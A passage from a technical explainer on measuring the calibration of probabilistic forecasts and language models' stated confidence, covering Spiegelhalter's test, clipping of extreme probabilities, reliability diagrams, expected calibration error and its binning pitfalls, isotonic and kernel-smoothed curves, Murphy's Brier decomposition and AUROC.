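The numerator of *z* is the sum of the differences between actual and promised scores, and the denominator is the standard deviation the sum would have if the forecasts were calibrated and the outcomes independent. Under those conditions, *z* is approximately standard normal. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), which uses the statistic to rank classifiers, rejects calibration when *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The test needs no bins, and *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) lists it among the most widely used formal calibration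 tests in machine learning and clinical prediction.

The test gives a *z* of 36.4 for the exaggerating forecaster, whose errors did not show up in the mean gap. It gives only 3.2 for the shifted forecaster, even though that forecaster's mean gap was almost eight standard errors from zero. The weight 1 − 2*p* changes sign at one half, so if forecasts are consistently too high or too low, the errors on either side of one half cancel. For example, if a forecaster states 0.3 where the chance is 0.2 and 0.7 where it is 0.6, on equally many questions, every forecast is 0.1 too high but the expected numerator is zero.

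A miscalibrated forecaster can show no mean gap and still pass Spiegelhalter's test. Suppose it states 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95 for four equal groups of questions whose true chances are 0.10, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.90. Its mean forecast matches the base rate of 0.5, and the Brier score expected from its stated probabilities equals the one expected from the true chances, 0.1375. But its forecasts are too extreme at 0.05 and 0.95 and not extreme enough at 0.35 and 0.65, which only a comparison at each level would reveal. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) notes that the test assesses calibration only globally.

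Some evidence also suggests that Spiegelhalter's test has less power than its main alternative, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts forecasts into groups and compares the expected and observed counts in each. The *comprehensive review* reports that when researchers deliberately spoiled a classifier's calibration, Spiegelhalter's test gave weaker evidence of miscalibration than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test did.

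*z* depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the fault. With ten times as many questions and the same pattern of errors, the exaggerating forecaster's *z* would rise from 36 to about 115. The difference between its actual score and the score implied by its stated probabilities would stay at 0.138, so that difference is better for comparing checkpoints tested on different numbers of questions. A report of exactly 0 or 1 adds nothing to the denominator of *z*, so the formula divides by zero for a model that only ever states 0 or 1. No test is necessary in that case, because a single miss shows that the model is miscalibrated.

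### Models that stay in the middle

Like the accurate forecaster, the cautious one gives no near-certain answers, so a share of zero doesn't show that a model is calibrated. Real models can be overconfident or too cautious, and both errors sometimes appear within one study. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Qwen-32B gave near-certain probabilities to events that happened half the time. With what the study calls a narrative prompt, two Claude Sonnet models gave probabilities of 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

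Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, found a similar split when they asked models whether film reviews were positive or negative. They rescaled each model's stated probabilities by dividing the log odds by a constant called the temperature. The best temperature for Claude 3 was 0.64, which turns a stated probability of 0.90 into 0.97. For Mixtral it was 1.39, which turns 0.90 into 0.83. Claude 3 was therefore underconfident and Mixtral overconfident on the same reviews.

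Researchers disagree about whether forecasting systems should push their probabilities toward 0 or 1. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that doing so lowered the Brier score of averaged model forecasts, with the largest improvements for forecasts that started between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log odds of each averaged forecast by a fixed factor of √3. This worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 and increased the squared inconsistency between forecasts for an event and for its negation by 61%.

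Any such fixed correction assumes that the forecasts are underconfident by a particular amount. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 moves the cautious forecaster's 0.60 to 0.67, closer to the true chance of 0.80, but it also moves the accurate forecaster's 0.80 to 0.92. It puts every report of 0.85 or more above the 0.95 cut-off. A developer who adds this step between two versions of a system will see the share of extreme reports jump even though the underlying model hasn't changed.

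Averaging several sampled probabilities for each question can lower the share of near-certain answers. If four samples are 0.99 and a fifth is 0.60, the average is 0.91, so many single samples can be near-certain while few averages are. An evaluator who compares two checkpoints has to compute the share the same way for both.

### Round numbers and the choice of scale

Language models state some probabilities more often than others. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six newer models for whole numbers from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values made up more than three quarters of its reports. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, the two Llama 4 models 90, and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly gave 100.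 All six models were right less often than their most common value implied.

The exact figures need some caution. For all six models, the shortfall in accuracy at the probability the model states most often grows by exactly four percentage points from one dataset to the next, and real measurements are rarely so uniform. But the clustering itself agrees with the earlier work.

Because stated probabilities cluster on a few values, small changes in the cut-off or in those values can change the share sharply. If a model gives 95% in four answers out of ten, a cut-off of "0.95 or above" counts all of those answers, and "above 0.95" counts none. If the most common stated probability moves from 90% to 95% between checkpoints, the share at "0.95 or above" can rise from almost zero to 40%, although the stated probability in those answers has risen by only five points. Also reporting the share at "0.90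 or above" would reveal such a shift, because that share would barely change.

The share of extreme answers also depends on the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a 9 converts to 0.9 and a 10 to 1, so only a 10 counts as extreme. On a scale from 0 to 20, a 19 counts as well. Dai and Wang also tried a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence at all, and the models kept answering near the top. A 95 on that scale converts to a confidence of only 0.875, so a model's habitual 95 would no longer count as extreme.

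Other parts of the prompt can greatly affect confidence. Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its four best guesses on science questions, with a probability for each, and used the most probable guess as the answer. The calibration error fell from 0.234 with a single guess to 0.065. But for Claude 1 on trivia questions, the same change raised the error from 0.049 to 0.075.

### Limits on the reported probability

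Many evaluations restrict or adjust extreme probabilities. A form may accept only 1% to 99%, or a program may clip the reports, replacing any value outside certain limits with the nearest limit. A common reason is that the log score is infinite if a model states 0 for something that happens. Models do state 0, as in one reply quoted by Wang, Szarvas and colleagues that gives exactly 0.0 to one of six emotions.

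Clipping reported probabilities at 0.001 and 0.999, or at 0.01 and 0.99, does not change the share at a cut-off of 0.05. Clipping at 0.05 and 0.95 moves every more extreme report exactly onto the cut-off, so the share stays the same if the definition counts reports "at or beyond" the cut-off and drops to zero if it counts only those "beyond" it. Under either definition, a report of 0.9999 becomes indistinguishable from one of 0.95. A form that does not accept extreme values is harder to correct for than clipping, because a model given the limits may report different numbers within them.

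The effect on the log score is larger. The last column of this table shows the average penalty for a model that always states 100% confidence and is right 80% of the time.

| Limits | Largest possible log penalty | Average penalty of the model that always states 100% |
|---|---|---|
| None | unlimited | infinite |
| 0.001 and 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.38 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.93 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.64 |

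An honest report of 80% would have an expected penalty of 0.50 under any of these limits, so the tightest limits make the penalty for false certainty quite mild. Tight limits can also change a ranking. Clipping at 0.05 and 0.95 improves the exaggerating forecaster's log score from 0.777 to 0.651, which moves it from last among the original four to third, ahead of the constant forecaster at 0.693. Its 800 extreme reports then imply 40 errors instead of 16, so it also seems less overconfident. The same limits raise the expected penalty for a well-calibrated report of 0.999 from 0.008 to 0.054.

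Turtel and colleagues clipped probabilities at 0.001 and 0.999 during training, and note that this penalizes overconfidence at low probabilities less than the unclipped rule would. With clipping, reports of 0.001 and 0.00001 also receive the same reward.

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses a slightly different safeguard, which changes the incentives. It leaves the stated probability unchanged but, when scoring, raises the probability of the outcome that occurred to 0.001 if it was lower. A forecaster who states 0 then receives no penalty if the event doesn't happen and a penalty of 6.91 if it does. If the true chance is 0.002, the expected penalty is 0.0138 for stating 0 and 0.0144 for stating the truth. Stating 0 has the lower expected penalty for any true chance below about 0.0027. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, acknowledge that a log score with such a floor is no longer strictly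 proper. The advantage of stating 0 never exceeds about 0.001 per question, so it hardly affects an evaluation, but a training reward with this floor encourages false certainty about very unlikely events.

Mislabelled outcomes are a better argument for limiting stated probabilities. When 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster who correctly states 0.999 has an average log penalty 0.016 higher than one who states 0.989. Under the Brier score, the difference is only 0.0001. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* compares a perfectly calibrated forecaster with one who keeps every probability within fixed limits, and shows that the true probabilities may not get the best log score when some outcomes are mislabelled.

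Some evaluators leave out answers given with 100% confidence instead of clipping their probabilities. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reports the calibration error both with and without these answers, because a large number of them can hide how well calibrated the rest are. Both figures are needed for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which states 100% more often than any other value, because the figure without those answers would omit most of its responses.

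## Reliability diagrams and the errors read from them

A reliability diagram plots how often events happened against the probability stated for them. Because it compares the two at each level of probability, it can reveal errors that cancel out in an average. Cleve Hallenbeck tabulated rain forecasts this way in 1920, before the Brier score existed, using ten bins. Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Calibrate* that many researchers still use ten bins or fewer.

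### Drawing the diagram

We draw the diagram for the exaggerating forecaster by dividing the scale from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width and sorting its 1,000 forecasts into them. The 400 forecasts of 0.02 fall into the first bin, the 200 forecasts of 0.5 into the sixth, and the 400 forecasts of 0.98 into the last. For each of these bins we compute the mean stated probability and the share of events that happened. In the first bin the mean is 0.02 and 80 of 400 events happened, so we plot a point at 0.02 on the horizontal axis and 0.20 on the vertical axis. The other two bins give points at (0.50, 0.50) and (0.98, 0.80).

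We then add the diagonal, where stated probability and observed frequency are equal, and a histogram of the forecasts along the bottom. The table gives the points for the original four forecasters and the cautious one.

| Forecaster | Points (stated probability, observed frequency) | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | (0.20, 0.20), (0.50, 0.50), (0.80, 0.80) | on the diagonal |
| Constant | (0.50, 0.50) | a single point |
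| Shifted | (0.30, 0.20), (0.60, 0.50), (0.90, 0.80) | wholly below the diagonal |
| Exaggerating | (0.02, 0.20), (0.50, 0.50), (0.98, 0.80) | flatter than the diagonal |
| Cautious | (0.40, 0.20), (0.50, 0.50), (0.60, 0.80) | steeper than the diagonal |

A curve wholly below the diagonal means that events happen less often than forecast at every stated probability. A curve flatter than the diagonal means that the forecasts are too extreme, because events happen more often than forecast when the stated probability is low and less often when it is high. The curve for GPT-4's forecasts on Manifold questions had this shape. A curve steeper than the diagonal means that the forecasts are not extreme enough. For example, events given a probability of 0.60 might happen 80% of the time, and events given 0.40 might happen 20% of the time.

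Telling these shapes apart requires forecasts both above and below 50%. A model that rates its own answers often gives no probability below 80%, so the diagram shows only the right-hand end of its curve. If that end is below the diagonal, the model is overconfident, but the diagram can't show whether it would also give its doubtful answers probabilities that are too high.

The histogram is necessary because the points don't show how many forecasts each one represents. Suppose another forecaster states 0.02 and 0.98 on only 100 questions each and 0.5 on the other 800, with the same observed frequencies. Its points are identical to those of the exaggerating forecaster, but only a fifth of its forecasts are off by 0.18, compared with four fifths of the exaggerating forecaster's. Xenopoulos and colleagues mention drawing larger markers for bins with more forecasts as another way to show this.

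### Intercept and slope

Two numbers can summarize the curve. We fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log odds of the stated probabilities:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A calibrated forecaster has an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The intercept is the log odds of yes when the forecaster states 0.5, so a negative intercept means forecasts of 0.5 are too high.

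| Forecaster | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | 0 | undefined |
| Shifted | −0.54 | 0.90 |
| Exaggerating | 0 | 0.36 |
| Cautious | 0 | 3.42 |

The shifted forecaster's slope is below 1, even though its curve is parallel to the diagonal, because adding 0.1 to a probability changes the log odds more near the ends of the scale. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log odds, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.81. So a slope of 0.90 is not good evidence of exaggeration when the intercept is far from zero.

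The same regression can also correct forecasts. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* describes the method under its usual name, Platt scaling, which fits a logistic function by minimizing the log score. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues fitted a temperature to judgments of film reviews, which is the special case where the intercept is zero and the slope is 1 divided by the temperature. Their temperatures give slopes of 1.56 for Claude 3 and 0.72 for Mixtral.

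The intercept and slope, unlike the mean gap, can stay the same when the mix of questions changes. Removing the 400 questions with a true chance of 0.8 lowers the exaggerating forecaster's mean gap to −0.12. Its intercept stays at 0 and its slope at 0.36 because the remaining points lie on the same fitted curve.

The regression can't use forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, because their log odds are infinite. An evaluator has to clip them first, and the choice of clipping limits affects the slope. Suppose a model states only 0 and 1, and events happen 20% of the time after a 0 and 80% of the time after a 1. The slope is 0.30 if the evaluator clips at 0.01 and 0.99, but 0.20 if the limits are 0.001 and 0.999.

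An intercept and a slope also can't describe every curve. The forecaster described earlier states 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95 when the true chances are 0.10, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.90. Its intercept is 0 and its slope is 0.90, which on 1,000 questions is less than two standard errors from 1. The fault is visible in the diagram, where the points at 0.35 and 0.65 are 0.15 away from the diagonal.

Two parameters seem to be enough to describe an image classifier's reliability curve. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) fitted logistic and similar two-parameter curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers. Data simulated from the fitted curves had almost the same calibration error as the real data. Language models' stated probabilities cluster on round numbers, so it is safer to look at the diagram before relying on such a fit.

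### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the forecasts. If bin *k* contains *n<sub>k</sub>* of the *n* forecasts, with mean stated probability *p̄<sub>k</sub>* and observed frequency *ȳ<sub>k</sub>*, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\bar p_k-\bar y_k\big|.$$

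The ECE is 0 for both the accurate and the constant forecaster. It is 0.10 for the shifted forecaster, whose points are all 0.10 below the diagonal. For the exaggerating forecaster it is 0.4 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.144, although that forecaster's mean gap is zero.

The absolute mean gap can never exceed the ECE. The mean gap is the weighted sum of the signed differences in the bins, and by the triangle inequality the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values:

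$$\big|\bar p-\bar y\big| = \Big|\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar p_k-\bar y_k)\Big| \le \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\bar p_k-\bar y_k\big| = \text{ECE}.$$

The ECE equals the absolute mean gap if no two bins err in opposite directions, as with the shifted forecaster. If the ECE is well above the absolute mean gap, some of the bins' errors cancel in the mean.

The inequality holds for any set of bins that covers every forecast, so it can be used to check published figures. Spiro reports an ECE of 0.115 and a mean gap of 0.118 for GPT-4o, which narrowly violates it. The difference is too small to affect his conclusions, but the two figures can't both have been computed from the same forecasts using the definitions above. He may have used bin midpoints instead of mean stated probabilities, or his bins may have left out forecasts that fall on an edge. Xenopoulos and colleagues, for example, exclude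 the lower edge from each bin, so a forecast of exactly 0 has no bin.

ECE doesn't record the direction of an error. The cautious forecaster has an ECE of 0.16, close to the exaggerating forecaster's 0.144, but the two need opposite corrections. If training turned the first into the second, the ECE would improve slightly while the forecasts went from much too cautious to much too extreme. The slope would reveal the change by falling from 3.42 to 0.36.

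### Positive ECE for calibrated forecasters

The accurate forecaster has an ECE of 0 only because we made the outcomes match the true chances exactly. With random outcomes, the frequency in each bin would be a little too high or too low, and ECE counts both as errors. If each bin has a single stated probability *p<sub>k</sub>*, the expected ECE of a calibrated forecaster is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}.$$

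For the accurate forecaster, this is 0.018 on 1,000 questions and 0.058 on 100. *V-ECE* (2026) attributes the problem to using the same data both to estimate the frequency in each bin and to measure the distance from it.

Using more bins leaves fewer forecasts in each, which adds noise. A calibrated forecaster who spreads 1,000 forecasts evenly between 0 and 1 has an expected ECE of about 0.031 with ten bins and 0.044 with twenty. With 200 forecasts and ten bins, the expected ECE is 0.070, so a measured ECE of 0.05 would be no evidence of miscalibration. An evaluator can estimate the ECE any model would have if it were calibrated by repeatedly simulating outcomes from its stated probabilities and computing the ECE each time.

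Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, giving it the confidence scores of a typical image classifier and measuring its expected calibration error (ECE) on 200 images with 15 bins of equal width. The measured error was consistently large, although the true error was zero. They also found that this upward bias grows as the true error shrinks, so if training makes a model better calibrated, its measured ECE will tend to fall by less than its true error does.

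They then tested how much data is needed to detect miscalibration reliably. With a squared version of ECE, detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases the error had to exceed 10%. But each miscalibrated curve in that simulation lay entirely on one side of the diagonal, which is the kind of error the mean gap detects best. The formula for the mean gap's standard error implies that about 4,000 cases would give it an 80% chance of detecting the 2% error. ECE needs more data because it measures errors in either direction at every level of stated probability.

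Bins with equal numbers of forecasts reduce the bias compared with bins of equal width. Roelofs and colleagues recommend two further corrections. The first estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it. The second increases the number of bins until the observed frequencies no longer rise from each bin to the next, and uses the last number for which they did. The first did better on perfectly calibrated models and the second on realistic ones.

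### The number of bins

Wide bins cause the opposite problem, because errors can cancel within a bin. The forecaster that states 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95 has an ECE of 0.10 with a separate bin for each value, 0.05 with two bins, and zero with one bin. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the squared version of ECE. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that an estimate from limited data has to allow for both sampling noise and cancellation within bins.

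No number of bins is right for every dataset. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper limits on the bias and finds the number of bins that minimizes those limits. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number grows with the sample size but also depends on the distribution of confidence and on the true calibration curve, which the evaluator doesn't know.

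The choice of bins can change how well calibrated a model looks. Xenopoulos and colleagues drew one classifier's diagram in two ways. The model looked well calibrated when each bin held the same number of predictions, but poorly calibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 when the bins had equal width.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows how much a reliability diagram can change with the number of bins. It uses forecasts of the chance of rain the next day in Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, made by a weather model with a statistical correction. Diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width give three very different curves. The 10-bin curve has a sharp spike at a stated probability of about 0.25, which would suggest a serious fault in that range. But the data cover only 86 days, so the 10 bins hold fewer than nine forecasts each on average,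 and in a bin with three forecasts a single wet day raises the observed frequency by 33 percentage points.

The position of a bin edge can change the ECE even with plenty of data. Suppose the constant forecaster changes its answer from 0.5 to 0.501 on every question that resolves yes and to 0.499 on every question that resolves no. With ten bins, an edge at 0.5 separates the two answers, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.499. With eleven bins, both answers fall into the middle bin, and the ECE stays at 0.

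Such jumps may be rare in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, 2024) compared binned ECE with a smoothed version that can't jump and found that the two stayed close for pre-trained image classifiers. Those classifiers produce finely graded confidence scores, but a language model that often states exactly 0.5 or 0.9 puts many of its forecasts on the edges of the usual ten bins.

### Pooling adjacent violators

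Dimitriadis and colleagues propose letting the data determine the bins. Their method, CORP, assumes only that events with higher stated probabilities don't happen less often, and uses isotonic regression to find the curve that best fits the outcomes under this assumption.

The algorithm starts with the forecasts in order and treats each outcome as its own bin. Whenever a bin has a higher frequency than the next one, it merges the two and takes their average, and it repeats this until the frequencies never fall. Here is the result for eight forecasts:

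| Stated probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency after pooling | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome of 1 at 0.2 comes before a 0, so the algorithm merges them into a bin with a frequency of 0.5. The next outcome is also 0, which is lower than 0.5, so it joins the bin and lowers the frequency to 0.33. The outcomes at 0.6 and 0.7 merge in the same way. The diagram plots these frequencies against the stated probabilities, with each bin shown as a horizontal segment.

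The method doesn't require choosing a number of bins, so two researchers with the same data will draw the same curve. On the Niamey forecasts, it removes the spike. It also measures miscalibration as the improvement in the Brier score from replacing each stated probability with its pooled frequency. This replacement lowers the score from 0.232 to 0.214 for the corrected forecasts in Niamey, and from 0.266 to 0.200 for the raw output of the European weather centre's forecasting system. Part of any such improvement is due to chance, because the pooled frequencies are calculated from the same outcomes used to compute the score.

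Even a calibrated forecaster's curve will stray from the diagonal by chance. To show how far, Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate outcomes from the stated probabilities, recompute the curve, and repeat this many times. At each stated probability, the middle 90% of these curves forms a consistency band around the diagonal. A real curve that leaves the band is evidence of miscalibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues also offer confidence bands, which surround the estimated curve and show where the true curve is likely to be.

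For the shifted forecaster on 1,000 questions, the band at a stated probability of 0.3 runs from about 0.26 to 0.34, so the observed frequency of 0.20 is far outside it. On 100 questions, the band runs from about 0.18 to 0.42 and includes that frequency, but the point at 0.9 would still be just outside its band. When a curve has many points, some may fall outside their 90% bands by chance, so one point slightly outside is weak evidence of miscalibration. The bands also assume that the questions are independent.

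The method's main weakness is that it assumes the curve never falls. If a model's answers at 0.95 are right less often than its answers at 0.85, perhaps because it states 0.95 by default, the algorithm merges the two groups and draws a flat segment. The reader sees overconfidence but not the reversal. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that their curves were more accurate than binned ones at every sample size they simulated, but they simulated only calibrated forecasters, whose true curve always rises.

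### Kernel smoothing

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, do away with bins and allow the curve to fall. The height of their curve at a probability *t* is a weighted average of all the outcomes, in which forecasts close to *t* count most:

$$\hat\mu(t) = \frac{\sum_i K_\sigma(t,p_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K_\sigma(t,p_i)}.$$

The weights *K<sub>σ</sub>* follow a bell curve whose width, the bandwidth *σ*, sets the amount of smoothing. With a bandwidth of 0.05, a forecast 0.05 away from *t* has 61% of the weight of a forecast at *t*, and one 0.10 away has 14%. Near 0 and 1, part of the curve would extend beyond the scale, so Błasiok and Nakkiran reflect that part back inside to reduce the distortion there.

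Błasiok and Nakkiran also define a smoothed calibration error. They average the differences between outcome and forecast with the same weights, then add up the absolute values along the scale. More smoothing lets more errors of opposite sign cancel, so this error never rises as the bandwidth grows. The error equals the bandwidth at exactly one value, which they use as both the calibration error and the bandwidth of the diagram. A model with an error of 0.02 therefore gets a more detailed curve than one with an error of 0.15.

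The smoothed error is 0.10 for the shifted forecaster and 0.144 for the exaggerating one. Both values equal the ECE because neither forecaster makes opposite errors at nearby probabilities. The forecaster that moved from 0.5 to 0.499 and 0.501 does make such errors. Its smoothed error is about 0.02, while its ECE is 0 or 0.499 depending on the bins. A tiny change in the forecasts has only a small effect on the smoothed error.

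The thickness of the curve in the smoothed diagram shows the number of forecasts. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that the plot doesn't measure how informative the forecasts are. It compared two ways of recalibrating an image classifier and found the difference much harder to see in such plots than in its own diagrams, which include such a measure.

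### The mean gap on the same plot

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues draw smoothed diagrams with a black cross at the model's mean confidence and mean accuracy. The vertical distance from the cross to the diagonal is the size of the mean gap, and a cross below the diagonal means confidence exceeds accuracy on average. The reader can compare this average error with the errors at each confidence level. The shifted forecaster's cross would be at (0.60, 0.50), below the diagonal like its curve. The exaggerating forecaster's cross would be on the diagonal at (0.50, 0.50), although the two ends of its curve would be far from the diagonal.

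The cross also makes checkpoints easier to compare. On a fixed set of events, it can only move left or right. When a model rates its own answers, the cross can also move up or down as the model's accuracy changes.

Nakkiran and colleagues add two histograms at the bottom of the plot, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones, which also show how many confident answers were wrong. They fix the bandwidth at 0.05 so that their results can be compared with earlier studies that used bins. A fixed bandwidth is also better for comparing two checkpoints, because an automatically chosen one would change with the calibration error and make one curve smoother than the other.

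### Models that state only a few values

When a model uses only a dozen distinct probabilities, each value can have its own point on the diagram. Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend this for such forecasts over their own smoothing method, which would blur neighbouring values. One of their examples is a set of rain forecasts from Finland, all in multiples of 10%. If a model is right 70% of the time at 0.90 and 90% of the time at 0.95, and states both equally often, a smoothed curve with a bandwidth of 0.05 has a height of 0.83 at 0.95 instead of 0.90.

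Ordinary bins can also combine values by accident. They group 0.90 with 0.85 if each bin excludes its lower edge, and with 0.95 if each bin includes it. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts fail if the model states one value in 40% of its answers, because no rule based on the stated probability can divide those answers.

CORP works in this setting without changes. The software by Dimitriadis and colleagues switches to plotting separate points whenever the distinct values are at least 0.01 apart, which is always true of whole percentages. As the sample grows, the estimates also improve faster than they do for finely graded forecasts, because each value collects more outcomes.

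Observed frequencies are still imprecise for values that a model rarely states. If a model uses twelve values and states its top three as often as the models that Dai and Wang tested, the other nine appear in at most 150 of 600 answers, or about 17 each. With 17 answers, the standard error of an observed frequency can be as high as 0.12. An evaluator can merge rare values with their neighbours, preferably by a rule fixed before looking at the outcomes, and should show the number of answers behind each point.

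Two checkpoints may also state different probabilities. If one mostly states 0.90 and the other 0.95, their diagrams have few points in common. The evaluator can then compare intercepts and slopes, or use the same broad bins for both, with edges such as 0.875 that fall between the stated values.

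## Why a calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative

The constant forecaster passes every calibration check described so far. But it gives every question the same number, so it can't help anyone decide which of the 1,000 events to prepare for. A model's confidence in its answers can be uninformative in the same way. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, even though it gives its right and wrong answers the same number.

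### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms, one of which measures what the constant forecaster lacks. Suppose a forecaster states the value *p<sub>k</sub>* on *n<sub>k</sub>* of the *n* questions, and a share *ȳ<sub>k</sub>* of those resolve yes. With *ȳ* for the base rate,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

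Despite its name, the reliability term measures error and is best at zero. Resolution lowers the score, so more is better. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert describes reliability as the squared distance from the curve in the reliability diagram to the diagonal, and resolution as the squared distance from the curve to a horizontal line at the base rate.

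*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives a compact derivation in two steps. The expected Brier score of stating *p* when the chance is *q* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The same algebra holds with the observed frequency *ȳ<sub>k</sub>* in place of *q*, so the average score on the questions where the forecaster states *p<sub>k</sub>* is (*p<sub>k</sub>* − *ȳ<sub>k</sub>*)² + *ȳ<sub>k</sub>*(1 − *ȳ<sub>k</sub>*). Averaging over all the questions gives the reliability term plus the average variance of outcomes among questions with the same forecast. By the law of total variance, that average variance equals the variance of all the outcomes (uncertainty) minus the variance of the frequencies *ȳ<sub>k</sub>* (resolution).

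| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 0.072 | 0.25 | 0.178 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Shifted | 0.010 | 0.072 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Exaggerating | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.25 | 0.204 |

Siegert also shows that the reliability term equals the amount by which a forecaster's score would improve if each stated probability were replaced with its observed frequency. This replacement changes the shifted forecaster's 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and gives the exaggerating forecaster the same three values. Both then score 0.178, as the accurate forecaster does. Their original forecasts therefore carry as much information as the accurate forecaster's, but the stated probabilities are miscalibrated. If training turned the accurate forecaster into the exaggerating one, the Brier score would worsen by 0.026, but the model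 would be just as able to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

A forecast with some resolution can still score worse than the base rate alone. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore calls a forecast useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. The raw rain forecasts for Niamey fail this test. In the pooling-based decomposition by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the forecasts have a miscalibration of 0.066 and a resolution of 0.044, so they score 0.266, which is worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. The statistical correction reduced miscalibration to 0.018, but it also reduced resolution to 0.030. The raw forecasts seem to have contained more information than the corrected ones, though 86 days are too few to be sure.

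ECE can miss a difference in resolution between a language model's confidence signals. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for a measure based on consensus in the model's behavior, with no significant difference between the best and worst of its three signals. Yet the consensus measure had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The ECEs were computed on a different set of questions for each signal, and if the resolutions were too, some of the difference in resolution may be due to the questions.

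Resolution is also easy to overestimate. If every forecast has a different value, each *ȳ<sub>k</sub>* is 0 or 1, and resolution equals uncertainty, as it would for a perfect forecaster. The eight forecasts used earlier to illustrate pooling have a resolution of 0.25 before pooling and 0.104 after. Binning reduces the overestimate, but a forecaster who assigned ten values at random to 100 questions with a base rate of one half would still have an expected resolution of about 0.02. Binning can also keep the three terms from adding up to the Brier score, because the forecasts within a bin differ. Siegert avoids this by calculating each term as a difference between scores.

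### AUROC

Resolution does not depend on whether forecasts point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes an extreme case, a classifier that always predicts the opposite of what happens, which has the highest possible resolution and a reliability term of 1. If the accurate forecaster swapped its 0.2 and 0.8 forecasts, its resolution would stay at 0.072, but its Brier score would rise to 0.466.

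AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does depend on direction. It is the chance that a randomly chosen question that resolved yes has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that resolved no. Ties count half. Written over all pairs of a yes case *i* and a no case *j*, it is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{yes}}\,n_{\text{no}}}\sum_{i,\,j}\Big(\mathbf 1[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[p_i=p_j]\Big).$$

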